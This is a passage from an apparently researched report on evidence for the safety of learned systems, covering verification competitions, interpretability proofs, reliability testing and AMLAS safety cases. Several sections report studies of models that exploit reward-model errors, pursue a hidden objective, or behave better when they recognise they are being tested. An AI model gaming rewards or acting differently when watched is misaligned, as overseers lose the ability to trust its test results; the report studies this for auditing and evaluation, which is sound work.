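In the competition, each tool receives a network, a property and a time limit. It can prove the property, refute it with an input that violates it, or leave it unsettled. The main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the problems (93.8%), proving the property in 1,982 and refuting it in 1,182. A deliberately simple tool that used bounds without splitting settled 46%.

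| Networks | Weights | Proved by the winner | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognisers | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the properties were about robustness, meaning that a small change to the input shouldn't change the answer. The traffic-sign networks show why robustness is worth checking separately from accuracy. The most accurate of the three recognised 96% of German test signs, but in 36 of the 45 problems the winning tool found small pixel changes that made a network misread a sign. No tool proved robustness in any of the other nine problems.

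The problem set most similar to the pedestrian detector used a cut-down version of the object detector YOLO on images only 52 pixels square. The tools had to prove that, after any small change to the image, at least one box would still identify the same object with enough confidence. The winning tool proved this for 66 of the 72 problems.

The 93.8% figure covers problems selected for a competition, so it doesn't measure the share of real networks that engineers can verify. A set of problems entered the main track only if at least half of the competitors voted for it. Some proposers had also removed the images that were easy to verify, which lowered the figure. Difficulty also depends on more than size, since the winner settled every problem on VGG-16 but only 61.5% of those on the tiny vision transformers. Transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, contain operations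 that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The proposers also simplified the two transformers in the competition, which classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Nguyen mentions networks with trillions of parameters, thousands of times as many as VGG-16.

More generally, *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports that methods for verifying robustness can handle only a limited number of neurons, or a limited number of inputs changing at once.

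Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but they give up accuracy. One of the competition's classifiers, trained to tolerate changes of up to 2 levels out of 255 in each pixel value, was right on 83.5% of test images and provably robust on 66.0%. A network with the same architecture, trained to tolerate changes of up to 8 levels, was right on 57.2% and provably robust on 35.5%.

### Checking the provers

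A proof can be wrong if the tool that produced it is faulty. The competition's organisers usually don't know the right answers, so when tools disagree, they check whether the tool claiming a violation can produce an input that causes one. If every tool wrongly reported a proof, there would be no disagreement and the error might go unnoticed. The organisers counted 94 answers from one high-ranking tool as incorrect, and one from the winner, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden violations.

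For example, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the winner reported 123. This may be a real advance, but a false proof would be hard to expose because the proposers had already removed the images for which they could find a violation. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other problems. Rounding is another difficulty because many tools analyze the network in exact arithmetic, while the computer running it rounds numbers.

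Two researchers built Vibecheck, the tool that came second, in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it, but trusting its proofs for that reason is outcome validation of the verifier. The organisers' long-term answer is to require tools to write out each proof so that another program can check it. People could then trust a proof without relying on the tool's record.

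### A specification can leave out the danger

Suppose the developers of the pedestrian detector prove that it still finds the woman in one test photograph after any change of up to 2 levels in each pixel value. The proof covers every combination of such changes, which is far more than a test could cover. But it doesn't cover fog, rain or a different coat, which change many pixels by much more than 2 levels.

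The proof also depends on the photograph's label. If the people who labelled the photograph overlooked a child behind a van, the developers could prove that the detector reliably gives an answer that omits the child. A robustness proof of this kind extends a test result to images close to the one tested, but its standard of correctness comes from the same labelled data as the test. It therefore provides less independent evidence about the design than the word "proof" suggests.

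A standard with independent support can still be incomplete. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) point out that most proofs about these networks concern the advice for a single situation. But whether two aircraft collide depends on a long sequence of advice, because each piece changes the aircraft's path and therefore the advice that follows. Bak and Tran divided the possible states into small cells and worked backwards from collisions. Where they couldn't prove safety, they used smaller cells until they found cases in which the original networks allowed a collision. The finding concerns an early prototype, but it shows that a network can satisfy sensible rules about individual pieces of advice and still be dangerous.

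Bak and Tran's analysis is also design verification, but against a better specification. It assumes that aircraft fly in a certain way, and only observations can establish whether real aircraft do so and whether their sensors report the right positions. Likewise, after any proof that a network in a physical system meets its specification, validation is still needed to establish whether meeting it keeps people safe.

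For many learned components, nobody has a specification that covers the danger. Partly for this reason, Bensalem and colleagues think developers are unlikely to make such components as reliable as the best conventional software. They recommend statistical guarantees about how often a component fails in use, so the safety case would again rest on outcomes.

### Testing a claim about a mechanism

Interpretability researchers start from the network rather than from a specification. They look for a pattern in its weights or activations (the numbers it computes for a particular input) and propose an explanation of what some part of the network does. To test the explanation, they might set an activation to zero, increase it, or replace it with its value from another input, and see whether the output changes as predicted.

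In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this with a network small enough to understand almost completely. It takes four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points, which were right 99.92% of the time on average.

Their explanation has two steps. An attention head, the part of the network that determines which inputs to draw on, gives more weight to larger numbers. The network then copies the number with the most weight. On average, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller would. Given 12, 25, 40 and 41, the head therefore puts about 77% of its attention on 41 and nearly all the rest on 40, so the network outputs 41.

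Some of the evidence for this explanation came directly from the weights. The researchers broke the matrix that controls attention into simpler patterns, ordered by strength. The strongest was about 620 times as strong as the next, and it rose steadily with the size of the number, as the explanation requires. This check doesn't require knowing how well the network performs.

If the network only picks out the largest number, the order of the four numbers shouldn't matter. Gross and colleagues also tested this by setting to zero the part of the attention calculation that depends on position. Average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, so that part was evidently doing nothing useful. This test is less independent of outcomes because, like an ordinary performance test, it measures how often the network gives the right answer.

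### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross and colleagues then used their explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. Running all 16.8 million possible inputs gives the exact accuracy, but this method is infeasible for larger networks because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 6 × 10^18 sequences of just four words. If the explanation is right, many inputs are alike in every way that matters, and a proof can deal with them together.

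| Method of proof | Operations (approximate) | Proved accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the network's main parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle method needs about four million times less computation than running every input and loses less than five percentage points, while the shortest proofs lose much more. A proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. The unexplained parts may look like harmless noise in practice, but the worst case grows quickly when nobody knows how the noise in one part combines with the noise in another. Gross and colleagues identify this as the main obstacle to using the method on larger models.

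An important advantage of compact proofs over ordinary interpretability is that a mistaken explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false, because the proof has to hold for the actual weights. Researchers can therefore get ideas from the network's behaviour without relying on that behaviour to justify the guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, because a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound and a simpler one gives a shorter proof.

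This evidence meets all three conditions of separation. The task of finding the largest of four numbers has an exact arithmetic definition, the check is a proof, and the weights stay fixed. However, the networks have only one layer and roughly 8,300 weights. Gross and colleagues say their method can cover any aspect of performance that has a formal specification, but nobody has one for a pedestrian detector.

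### An audit of a model with a hidden objective

Researchers have only partial explanations of large language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether such explanations help people discover something a developer would want to know.

The researchers first gave a language model an objective that its users wouldn't expect. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The researchers taught their model about supposed errors in this scoring, such as higher scores for recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had acquired a general tendency to do whatever it expected reward models to score highly.

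Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data all discovered the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not discover it.

The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, prompting the model to behave in revealing ways and using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and label it, for example, "errors in reward models". The label is a hypothesis, which they can test by searching for further examples or by changing the feature and observing the effect on the model's output.

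The audit is good evidence that access to more than a model's replies can help auditors. It is weaker evidence that interpretability alone helps, because the successful teams also had the training data, and four teams are too few to separate the two effects. The researchers could also check the teams' answers because they had planted the objective themselves. An auditor of a commercial model has no known objective to check against, and the model's developers may not know what it learned.

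Marks and colleagues' evidence that the model had this objective was also behavioural, based on what it did in situations unlike those in its training. This is a reasonable way to establish that a tendency is general, but it means that the internal evidence was judged against outcomes.

A language model's written reasoning is easier for auditors to read than its activations, but it is only partial evidence of the model's internal process because it can omit considerations that affected the answer.

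### Is this evidence about the design or about outcomes?

Interpretability researchers usually confirm an explanation by checking how well it predicts what the network does. If a safety case lists the explanation as evidence about the design and the network's test results as evidence about outcomes, it may count the same behaviour twice.

Defenders of interpretability can reply that an intervention is a new experiment. Nobody switches off half of a detector's attention on the road, so a deployment test doesn't already include the result. The case of the bears in the snow shows how much this reply can establish.

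Suppose two networks each compute a number a, which is 1 if the photograph contains a bear's shape and 0 if not, and a number b, which is 1 if it contains snow. Each network reports a bear if its score is above 0.5:

Network A: score = 0.9a + 0.1b

Network B: score = 0.1a + 0.9b

If every bear in the photographs stands in snow and no dog does, both networks score 1 for every bear and 0 for every dog, so no test on these photographs can distinguish them. But if a researcher sets b to zero while showing them a bear, Network A's score falls to 0.9 and Network B's to 0.1. From this she can predict that Network B will miss a bear on grass, although she has no photograph of one.

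However, she has to know that b stands for snow. If she chose the label by looking at the photographs that make b equal to 1, she would have seen a bear in the snow every time, and a would be 1 for exactly the same photographs. To tell the two apart, she needs photographs of snow without bears or bears without snow. Once she has these, she could simply test the networks on them. In this case the intervention helps her understand the failure, but it adds little to a well-chosen outcome test.

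Interventions are more useful when researchers can create a condition inside the network that they can't easily create in its input. For example, a language model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, and its developers can't be sure they have removed every clue. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Anthropic reports that its researchers found internal representations connected with recognising artificial situations and suppressed them. In some tests, the model then acted against its developers' intentions somewhat more often. An ordinary test of the unaltered model could not have shown this. But suppressing a representation can also disturb other parts of the computation, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of an equally large change elsewhere in the network.

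The reply therefore holds if the researchers label the internal quantity using inputs that separate the plausible explanations, state what they expect before they intervene, and test the prediction on data that play no part in the safety case's evidence about outcomes. The intervention then has the same standing as the laboratory measurement of α on a lump of iron. If the researchers instead revise their explanation until it fits the detector's test results, they have calibrated it to the outcomes, so it can't separately support the detector.

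Even a well-tested explanation has to be judged against a standard, and no handbook provides one for pedestrian detectors. Common knowledge is sometimes enough to reject a mechanism, such as one that identifies bears by the snow around them. Showing that a network has no such fault is much harder, because any part that researchers haven't explained could contain one. If researchers find that a detector relies on pavements to recognise people, a reviewer can treat this as a design flaw. But when they find no such flaw, the reviewer needs to know how often their methods detect flaws inserted deliberately, like the hidden objective that Marks and colleagues planted.

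## Are tests of outcomes enough when the design is opaque?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They trusted it because they had seen it work in many patients. The developers of a pedestrian detector could similarly ask a reviewer to trust it because it has found the pedestrians in many tests, even though nobody can interpret its weights. How much those tests prove depends on how many there were and how closely they resemble the conditions in which the detector will be used.

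### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose the detector misses a share p of pedestrians and each test pedestrian is an independent trial. The chance that it finds all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The developers can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p if a detector with a miss rate of p would have only a 5% chance of such a clean run:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

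The approximation works because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. The developers need about 30,000 test pedestrians and no misses to show that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000. One miss raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and three misses raise it to 7.8.

The same calculation works for failures per hour, mile or year.

| Claim to support | Failure rate | Failure-free use needed |
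|---|---|---|
| The detector rarely misses anyone | 1 in 10,000 pedestrians | 30,000 pedestrians |
| A driverless car kills no more people per mile than US drivers do | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| An aircraft's control system almost never fails catastrophically | 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years on one unit |
| A frontier model meets the threshold in Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case | 1 in 10 million per year | 30 million years |

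Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why the strict aviation figure is reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

### Why more testing doesn't close the gap

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Testers who looked only at such a system's inputs and outputs would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli say developers can rarely afford to test more than ten.

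Engineers had hoped to do better with reliability growth models. These estimate the latest version's reliability from the times between failures as programmers find and fix bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment in which removing bugs cut one program's chance of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after the 23rd bug was fixed. But failures would be so rare by then that finding that bug would take about 340,000 years of testing.

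Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total running time was about 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so the remaining ones take longer to find and each matters less. In one group of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

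They also asked what someone with no prior opinion should conclude from a clean record. If the system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only a 0.1% chance of running another million. An engineer who can test for only 1,000 hours, and wants even odds of a million more, must have had good reason to expect a million before the test began. That reason has to come from something other than the test, such as evidence about the design.

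Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that testers can run much faster than they run in use. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they can test it to the flight standard in about 16 months. Aircraft controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so the exception doesn't cover them. It is more relevant to language models, since a developer can run millions of test conversations at once. However, Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

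### What driverless mileage can show

The road figure in the table comes from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. To estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles over 400 years. At the time, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before releasing the cars. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles might be enough to demonstrate safety for injuries if the cars performed perfectly.

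Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. It also reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The published figures imply about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Chance can't plausibly account for the difference. With three crashes, the 95% upper confidence limit on Waymo's crash rate is 7.8 divided by the mileage, or 0.029 crashes per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21.

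The comparison depends on counting human and driverless crashes in the same way. Waymo must report even minor contact to the federal regulator, while many human crashes never reach the police. For injuries of any severity, Waymo raises the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% of crashes that go unreported, but it makes no such adjustment for serious injuries. It adjusts for where in each city its cars drive but not for the time of day. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made its own count and found 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police over about 50 million driverless miles, a lower rate than for human drivers (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*).

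The same mileage can't yet establish much about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. If none of Waymo's three serious crashes had been fatal, the upper limit on its rate of fatal crashes would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the national death rate, and if all three had been fatal, it would be 2.9. The national rate is also a rough standard for city streets, since it includes motorways and country roads. Fewer serious crashes probably mean fewer deaths, but that assumes driverless crashes are fatal about as often as those involving human drivers.

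More driving will help. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at just over 220 million miles in March, so the cars covered about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace they would need another 43 years to reach 8.8 billion. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on an engineers' mailing list, calculates that 100,000 cars driven for an hour on 250 days a year would need 14 years. A larger fleet gets there sooner, but it still has to drive the same number of miles, and it exposes more people to the cars while the evidence accumulates.

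Before Waymo releases a version of its software, it claims in a safety case that its cars are safe enough. It uses these crash figures only as a later check on whether its process worked.

### Trials that don't match the use

Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* defends such calculations as a way to check whether a claim would hold even in the best possible conditions, which he calls "invariance of everything". Real tests fall short of these conditions in several ways.

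The calculation assumes that developers draw their trials at random from the conditions in which people will use the system. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 by day and one in 100 at night. Its developers test it only by day, but on the road it meets a tenth of pedestrians at night. Overall, it will miss about one in 900, eleven times the daytime rate. Millions more daytime tests would make the developers more confident in an estimate that is too low.

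Testers can correct for darkness once they know it matters, by testing separately at night and weighting the results. Waymo makes a similar correction for location, because human drivers have serious crashes nearly four times as often per mile on its San Francisco routes as on its Phoenix routes. But reweighting can't make up for conditions that are missing from the data altogether. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow, so its 271.3 million miles can't show how the cars would drive in a Minnesota winter.

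A system's record in one country may not hold in another. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), the philosopher Juan Durán describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. The disagreement doesn't prove that Watson was wrong each time, but its American record was clearly a poor guide to how useful it would be elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini wrote of conventional software that nobody knew how to measure the difference between two environments well enough to apply a reliability estimate from one to the other.

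### A system that keeps changing

A failure-free record applies only to the version of the program that was run. Littlewood and Strigini consider a programmer who fixes a fault after a failure. The fix may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that could make the program. The surest way to find out is to run the changed program for another long period.

Engineers who build physical machines can often replace one weak part, show by testing that the new part is better, and rely on earlier evidence for the rest of the machine. Developers can't do this with a neural network, because retraining it to recognise wheelchair users may change every weight and therefore how it responds to cyclists.

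Suppose Waymo replaced its driving software every three months and a reviewer counted only miles driven by the current version. Fifty million miles without a death would support an upper limit of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the national rate. In practice, a reviewer would reasonably give earlier versions some weight. But how much weight to give them depends on how similar the new version is to the old ones in the ways that matter, which the mileage can't establish.

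The problem is worse for language models, since developers often replace them within months. To show that a model fails seriously in fewer than one conversation in a million, testers would need three million conversations without a serious failure for each version. Automated testing makes that number feasible if it can reliably detect serious failures.

### Tests that measure something else

If the testers overlook half of the failures, they need twice as many clean trials, or 6/p. If they overlook every failure of a particular kind, no number of trials will reveal it.

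SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, shows how hard it is to build a sound test. It gives a model 500 real problems from open-source software and runs checks on the model's repairs. OpenAI had programmers screen the problems for faults in 2024. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of these (59.4%), or about one in six of the whole set, had flawed checks that rejected correct repairs. The auditors also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Flawed checks lower a model's score and memorised answers raise it, so the two errors can partly cancel, and nobody can tell from the score alone how good the model is.

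A language model can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the share of cases in which a model's written reasoning referred to being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. They also found evidence that models act covertly less often when they recognise a test, so a good test result may be partly due to that recognition.

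Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and behaves well in all of those. If the tests are otherwise typical of its use, its testers need 3/[(1 − r)p] clean trials to show with about 95% confidence that its failure rate in use is below p. With r at 20.6%, they need only about 26% more trials than if the model recognised none, and they could easily run them.

This correction is probably much too small. Written reasoning shows that a model has recognised a test only when the model writes that down. Recognition is also unlikely to be spread evenly across the tests. To find out whether a model would deceive its developers, testers have to invent a situation in which deception would benefit the model, such as one with a convenient file of secrets and a supervisor who is about to leave. The details that make the test useful also make it easier to recognise. A model might recognise nearly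 all of these tests and hardly any of the ordinary ones, so an average of 20.6% would hide how often it recognises the tests where recognition matters most.

### Computational reliabilism

Some philosophers argue that good enough evidence of reliability can justify trust in an opaque system even if nobody ever understands how it works. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) call this view computational reliabilism. They developed it in reply to Humphreys's claim that simulations are essentially opaque to people.

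Durán and Formanek adapted the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. An unreliable machine may make one good cup by luck, but if a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next will probably be good too. Durán and Formanek say that a scientist may likewise believe a reliable simulation's result without following its billions of steps.

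She still needs grounds for calling it reliable. Durán and Formanek list four:

- verification and validation
- robustness analysis, in which scientists check whether quite different models give the same result
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses of similar methods
- expert knowledge

They consider expert knowledge weak on its own, and verification and validation stronger because these methods draw on mathematics. Unlike Goldman, they also require scientists to justify each source in turn, so someone who relies on a verification method must be able to give reasons for trusting it. They admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

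Durán later extended the view to machine learning and grouped what he calls reliability indicators into three types. The first concerns technical performance, such as error rates and careful handling of data. The second concerns whether the system makes proper use of scientific knowledge and expertise. The third comes from the wider community, through debate, replication and further experiments.

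Durán uses an example from 2016 to show why technical performance isn't enough. Two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a network to classify photographs of faces as "criminal" or "non-criminal". They had about 1,850 photographs and reported a score of about 95%. To rule out that the network had merely memorised the pictures, they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. This suggests that the two sets of photographs really did differ, and a reviewer who considered only the test results would have accepted the system. But the results don't show that the difference had anything to do with crime. Durán objects that who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, which the network had no information about.

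Computational reliabilism is therefore not the view that outcome tests are sufficient. Verification is part of the first item on Durán and Formanek's list, but it provides much less evidence for a pedestrian detector, whose weights are not derived from a theory. The developers can still consult experts and learn from other teams' failures, but their evidence about the finished weights comes mainly from validation.

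### Does sampling work for software?

The philosopher John Symons and his co-author Jack Horner question whether testers can learn about software by sampling at all. A program that makes 100 yes-or-no decisions can follow up to 2^100 different paths, or about 10^30. Testing them all at a million paths a second would take about 40 million billion years. Testers must therefore sample, but Symons and Horner argue that this may mislead them because software errors aren't distributed at random. A program can work on every path except one, and the neighbouring paths may give no hint of the fault.

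Bridges are easier to test because a bridge that holds a 40-tonne lorry will also hold a 30-tonne one in the same place. Littlewood and Strigini agree that engineers can't reason about software this way, because software fails under particular combinations of events rather than under too much of some identifiable stress. A neural network resembles a bridge in that its output usually changes smoothly with its input, but tiny changes to an image can still make it misread a traffic sign.

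A reliabilist can reply that the 3/p rule requires testers to choose their trials at random, but doesn't require errors to be scattered at random. If testers draw inputs at random from real use, the rule holds wherever the faults lie, just as a pollster who draws 1,000 names at random from the electoral roll can estimate a party's support even if all its voters live in the same town. Suppose a program fails only on 29 February. Testers who run it every day from March to December will see no failures however many copies they use, but those who draw dates at random from a four-year cycle have a 95% chance of including that day after about 4,400 draws.

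This reply seems right, but random sampling can show only that failures are rare on average in the use that the testers sampled. It can't show that a particular path is sound, or support a claim about new uses. The result also holds only if nobody is looking for the faults. People who want a language model to help them commit a crime try one wording after another until something works, and then share it. A failure that occurs in one ordinary conversation in a billion could then occur thousands of times in an afternoon.

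Durán and Formanek count Symons and Horner as partial allies, because Symons and Horner also think people can trust software even though they can't test every path. They disagree about what should justify that trust. Computational reliabilists can point out that sampling is only one of their grounds for trust, and that formal proofs and experience with similar programs can support claims about untested paths. This is a strong answer for conventional software, but its strength for a trained network depends on whether anyone has a specification to prove the network against and whether experience with other networks applies to it.

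### Knowing how a system fails

Alvarado, one of the critics Durán cites, makes a different objection. To rely on an artefact responsibly, people need to know how it fails as well as how often, which requires knowing about its inner features.

The engineer knows, for example, that the thermometer she used on her brake disc takes time to warm up because its tip has to absorb heat. She can therefore predict that it will read too low when the temperature rises quickly, even if she has never seen this happen. If she knew only that its readings were accurate to within one degree 99% of the time, she couldn't tell which ones to distrust.

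Durán's own comparison supports Alvarado here. Durán says that people trust microscopes partly because their makers use the laws of optics to build and calibrate them. But those laws explain what happens inside a microscope. Reliabilists are right that a user needn't know them, but somebody must have applied them to the lenses.

One reply reliabilists can give is that knowledge of the inner workings may belong to a community instead of an individual. Durán emphasises that large programs depend on modules, measurements and mathematical methods that other people have tested, and no one person understands all of them. This answers the objection for microscopes and most simulations, but not for a trained network, whose weights nobody understands.

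They also reply that people can learn how a system fails from its failures. Doctors learned from observing patients that aspirin could make the stomach bleed, long before they knew the mechanism. Durán gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software faults led to radiation overdoses. Programmers learned from the accidents to test more thoroughly, write clearer error messages and include independent safety devices.

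The Therac-25 also shows the limits of this reply. Investigators could work out what had gone wrong because they could examine the software, and other programmers could then look for the same mistakes in their own code. When a detector misses a cyclist, its developers learn only that it missed one cyclist in one set of conditions. They can collect similar cases and retrain, but they have to guess which cases the network treats as similar. Learning from failures is also acceptable only if society can tolerate the first few, which is doubtful for the events that frontier model developers worry about.

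Durán's view also has an internal difficulty. He defines reliability as a tendency to give true results across an appropriate range of cases, which he says is more than a track record. A driverless car that had never driven in snow could therefore already be reliable or unreliable in snow, but its record on dry roads can't show which. Reliabilists need another kind of evidence for cases that haven't occurred. Durán's second type of indicator is meant to supply it by connecting the system with established science. But the connection has to be to what the system computes, and having excellent traffic engineers on the team doesn't by itself ensure that the network uses what they know.

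### When somebody can check the output

The philosopher Eamon Duede argued in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) that a network's opacity does much less harm when scientists use the network to find ideas that they then justify independently. In one of his examples, from knot theory, researchers trained a network to predict one property of a knot from several others, and its success suggested that the properties were related in a way nobody had noticed. The researchers worked out what the relation might be and proved a theorem about it. The proof doesn't use the network, so a reader who distrusts neural networks can still accept the theorem.

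*A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (Engelhardt, 2026) makes a similar point about simulations that AI agents write. Physicists have long used library programs whose code they never read, but millions of other users have tested those programs, whereas a simulation an agent has just written has only one user. Engelhardt concludes that delegating work is safe where the delegator can still validate the result. Errors in a calendar app are easy to see, but a wrong trajectory can look as convincing as a right one, so students need to know which checks to demand.

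Durán describes a case from medicine in which the checks worked. Researchers using software from the company BenevolentAI identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other doctors warned that it might weaken patients' defences against other viruses. The researchers accepted that this limited who should take it, and further laboratory tests supported the original idea. The software only had to suggest a drug worth investigating, because doctors would not give the drug to patients based on that suggestion alone.

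Nobody can review each output of a pedestrian detector before the car acts on it, because the car has to brake within a second or so. Nor can anyone review each action of a language model that carries out hundreds an hour on a company's computers. Duede's argument therefore covers only part of what people want learned systems to do. For other uses, developers have to justify relying on outputs that nobody will check.

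They can sometimes bring a system back within it by adding an automatic check, such as a radar that brakes for any large object whether or not the camera's network has found a person. If the network and the radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person only once in a million. But their misses may not be independent. Suppose 1% of pedestrians are hard to detect, and each device misses a tenth of those, independently of the other, and no one else. Each still misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same person once in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as in the first case.

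Littlewood and Strigini report that programs written by separate teams for the same task did not fail independently. Running several versions together improved reliability, but much less than it would have with independent failures, partly because the same inputs were difficult for all of them. Engelhardt gives a similar warning about asking one AI model the same question twice, since both answers come from the same training and share its biases. For this reason, a second language model from the same developer is probably a weak check. A program that checks a mathematical proof line by line is a much stronger one, because each line can be easy to check even when the theorem is hard to prove.

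## How do existing safety cases for learned systems divide their evidence?

The developers of a pedestrian detector can base their safety case on a published method such as AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It divides the work into six stages and gives a template for the part of the argument that each stage should support. Engineers at the University of York devised AMLAS, and developers have since applied it in health care, cars and aerospace. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method in full. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a network for finding stop signs in video from a moving car.

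The table sorts the evidence from each stage. "Mixed" means that a check of the design relies partly on how a system performs.

| AMLAS stage | Typical evidence | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Hazard analysis, descriptions of the car and the roads | Design |
| 2. Requirements | Expert review, or simulation of a car that meets the requirements | Design or mixed |
| 3. Data | Counts and inspections of images and labels | Design |
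| 4. Learning | A log of development decisions, scores on internal test images | Mixed |
| 5. Model verification | Tests on unseen images, formal verification | Outcome, design or mixed |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the whole car, records of errors | Outcome |

### Checking requirements and data before training

Paterson and colleagues derive three requirements for a stop-sign detector from what the car must do. They ask how many stop signs the car could miss per 1,000 miles and still match a careful human driver, and how far ahead it must see a sign to brake comfortably. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of video frames where one is within 80 metres, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. These requirements meet the first condition of separation because they depend on traffic and brakes, not on what any network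 has achieved.

The developers then have to express the requirements in terms that suit machine learning. They require at least 0.90 on mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed signs, false alarms and the accuracy of the boxes. Paterson and colleagues say that developers must justify this step, and a reviewer can check it with arithmetic alone. A detector that finds the sign in 92% of frames, with perfect boxes and no false alarms, scores 0.92 and passes, although it misses 8% of frames and the original requirement allowed only 5%. If the 95% figure in that requirement is an average over all frames, a detector could also meet it while missing one sign in 20 completely, and the car would drive past that sign.

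The example's figures are only illustrative, but the exercise shows that design verification can find serious faults in a learned system before training.

The developers can also collect and check the data without running the network. Paterson and colleagues list the conditions that could affect the detector: four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, and three each of daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign. These make 1,728 combinations, and the developers must collect images of every one that can occur. In the example, they find that their images come from Germany and include signs that British roads don't have. They also find too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones.

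Hawkins and colleagues describe a real case in which such a check would have helped. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported excellent results from a model that detects acute kidney failure, but 93.6% of the patients in its training data were men. A reviewer could have seen from the patient records that the data didn't match the people a hospital treats, but would have needed to test the model on women to find out how much worse it was for them.

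### Development decisions justified by scores

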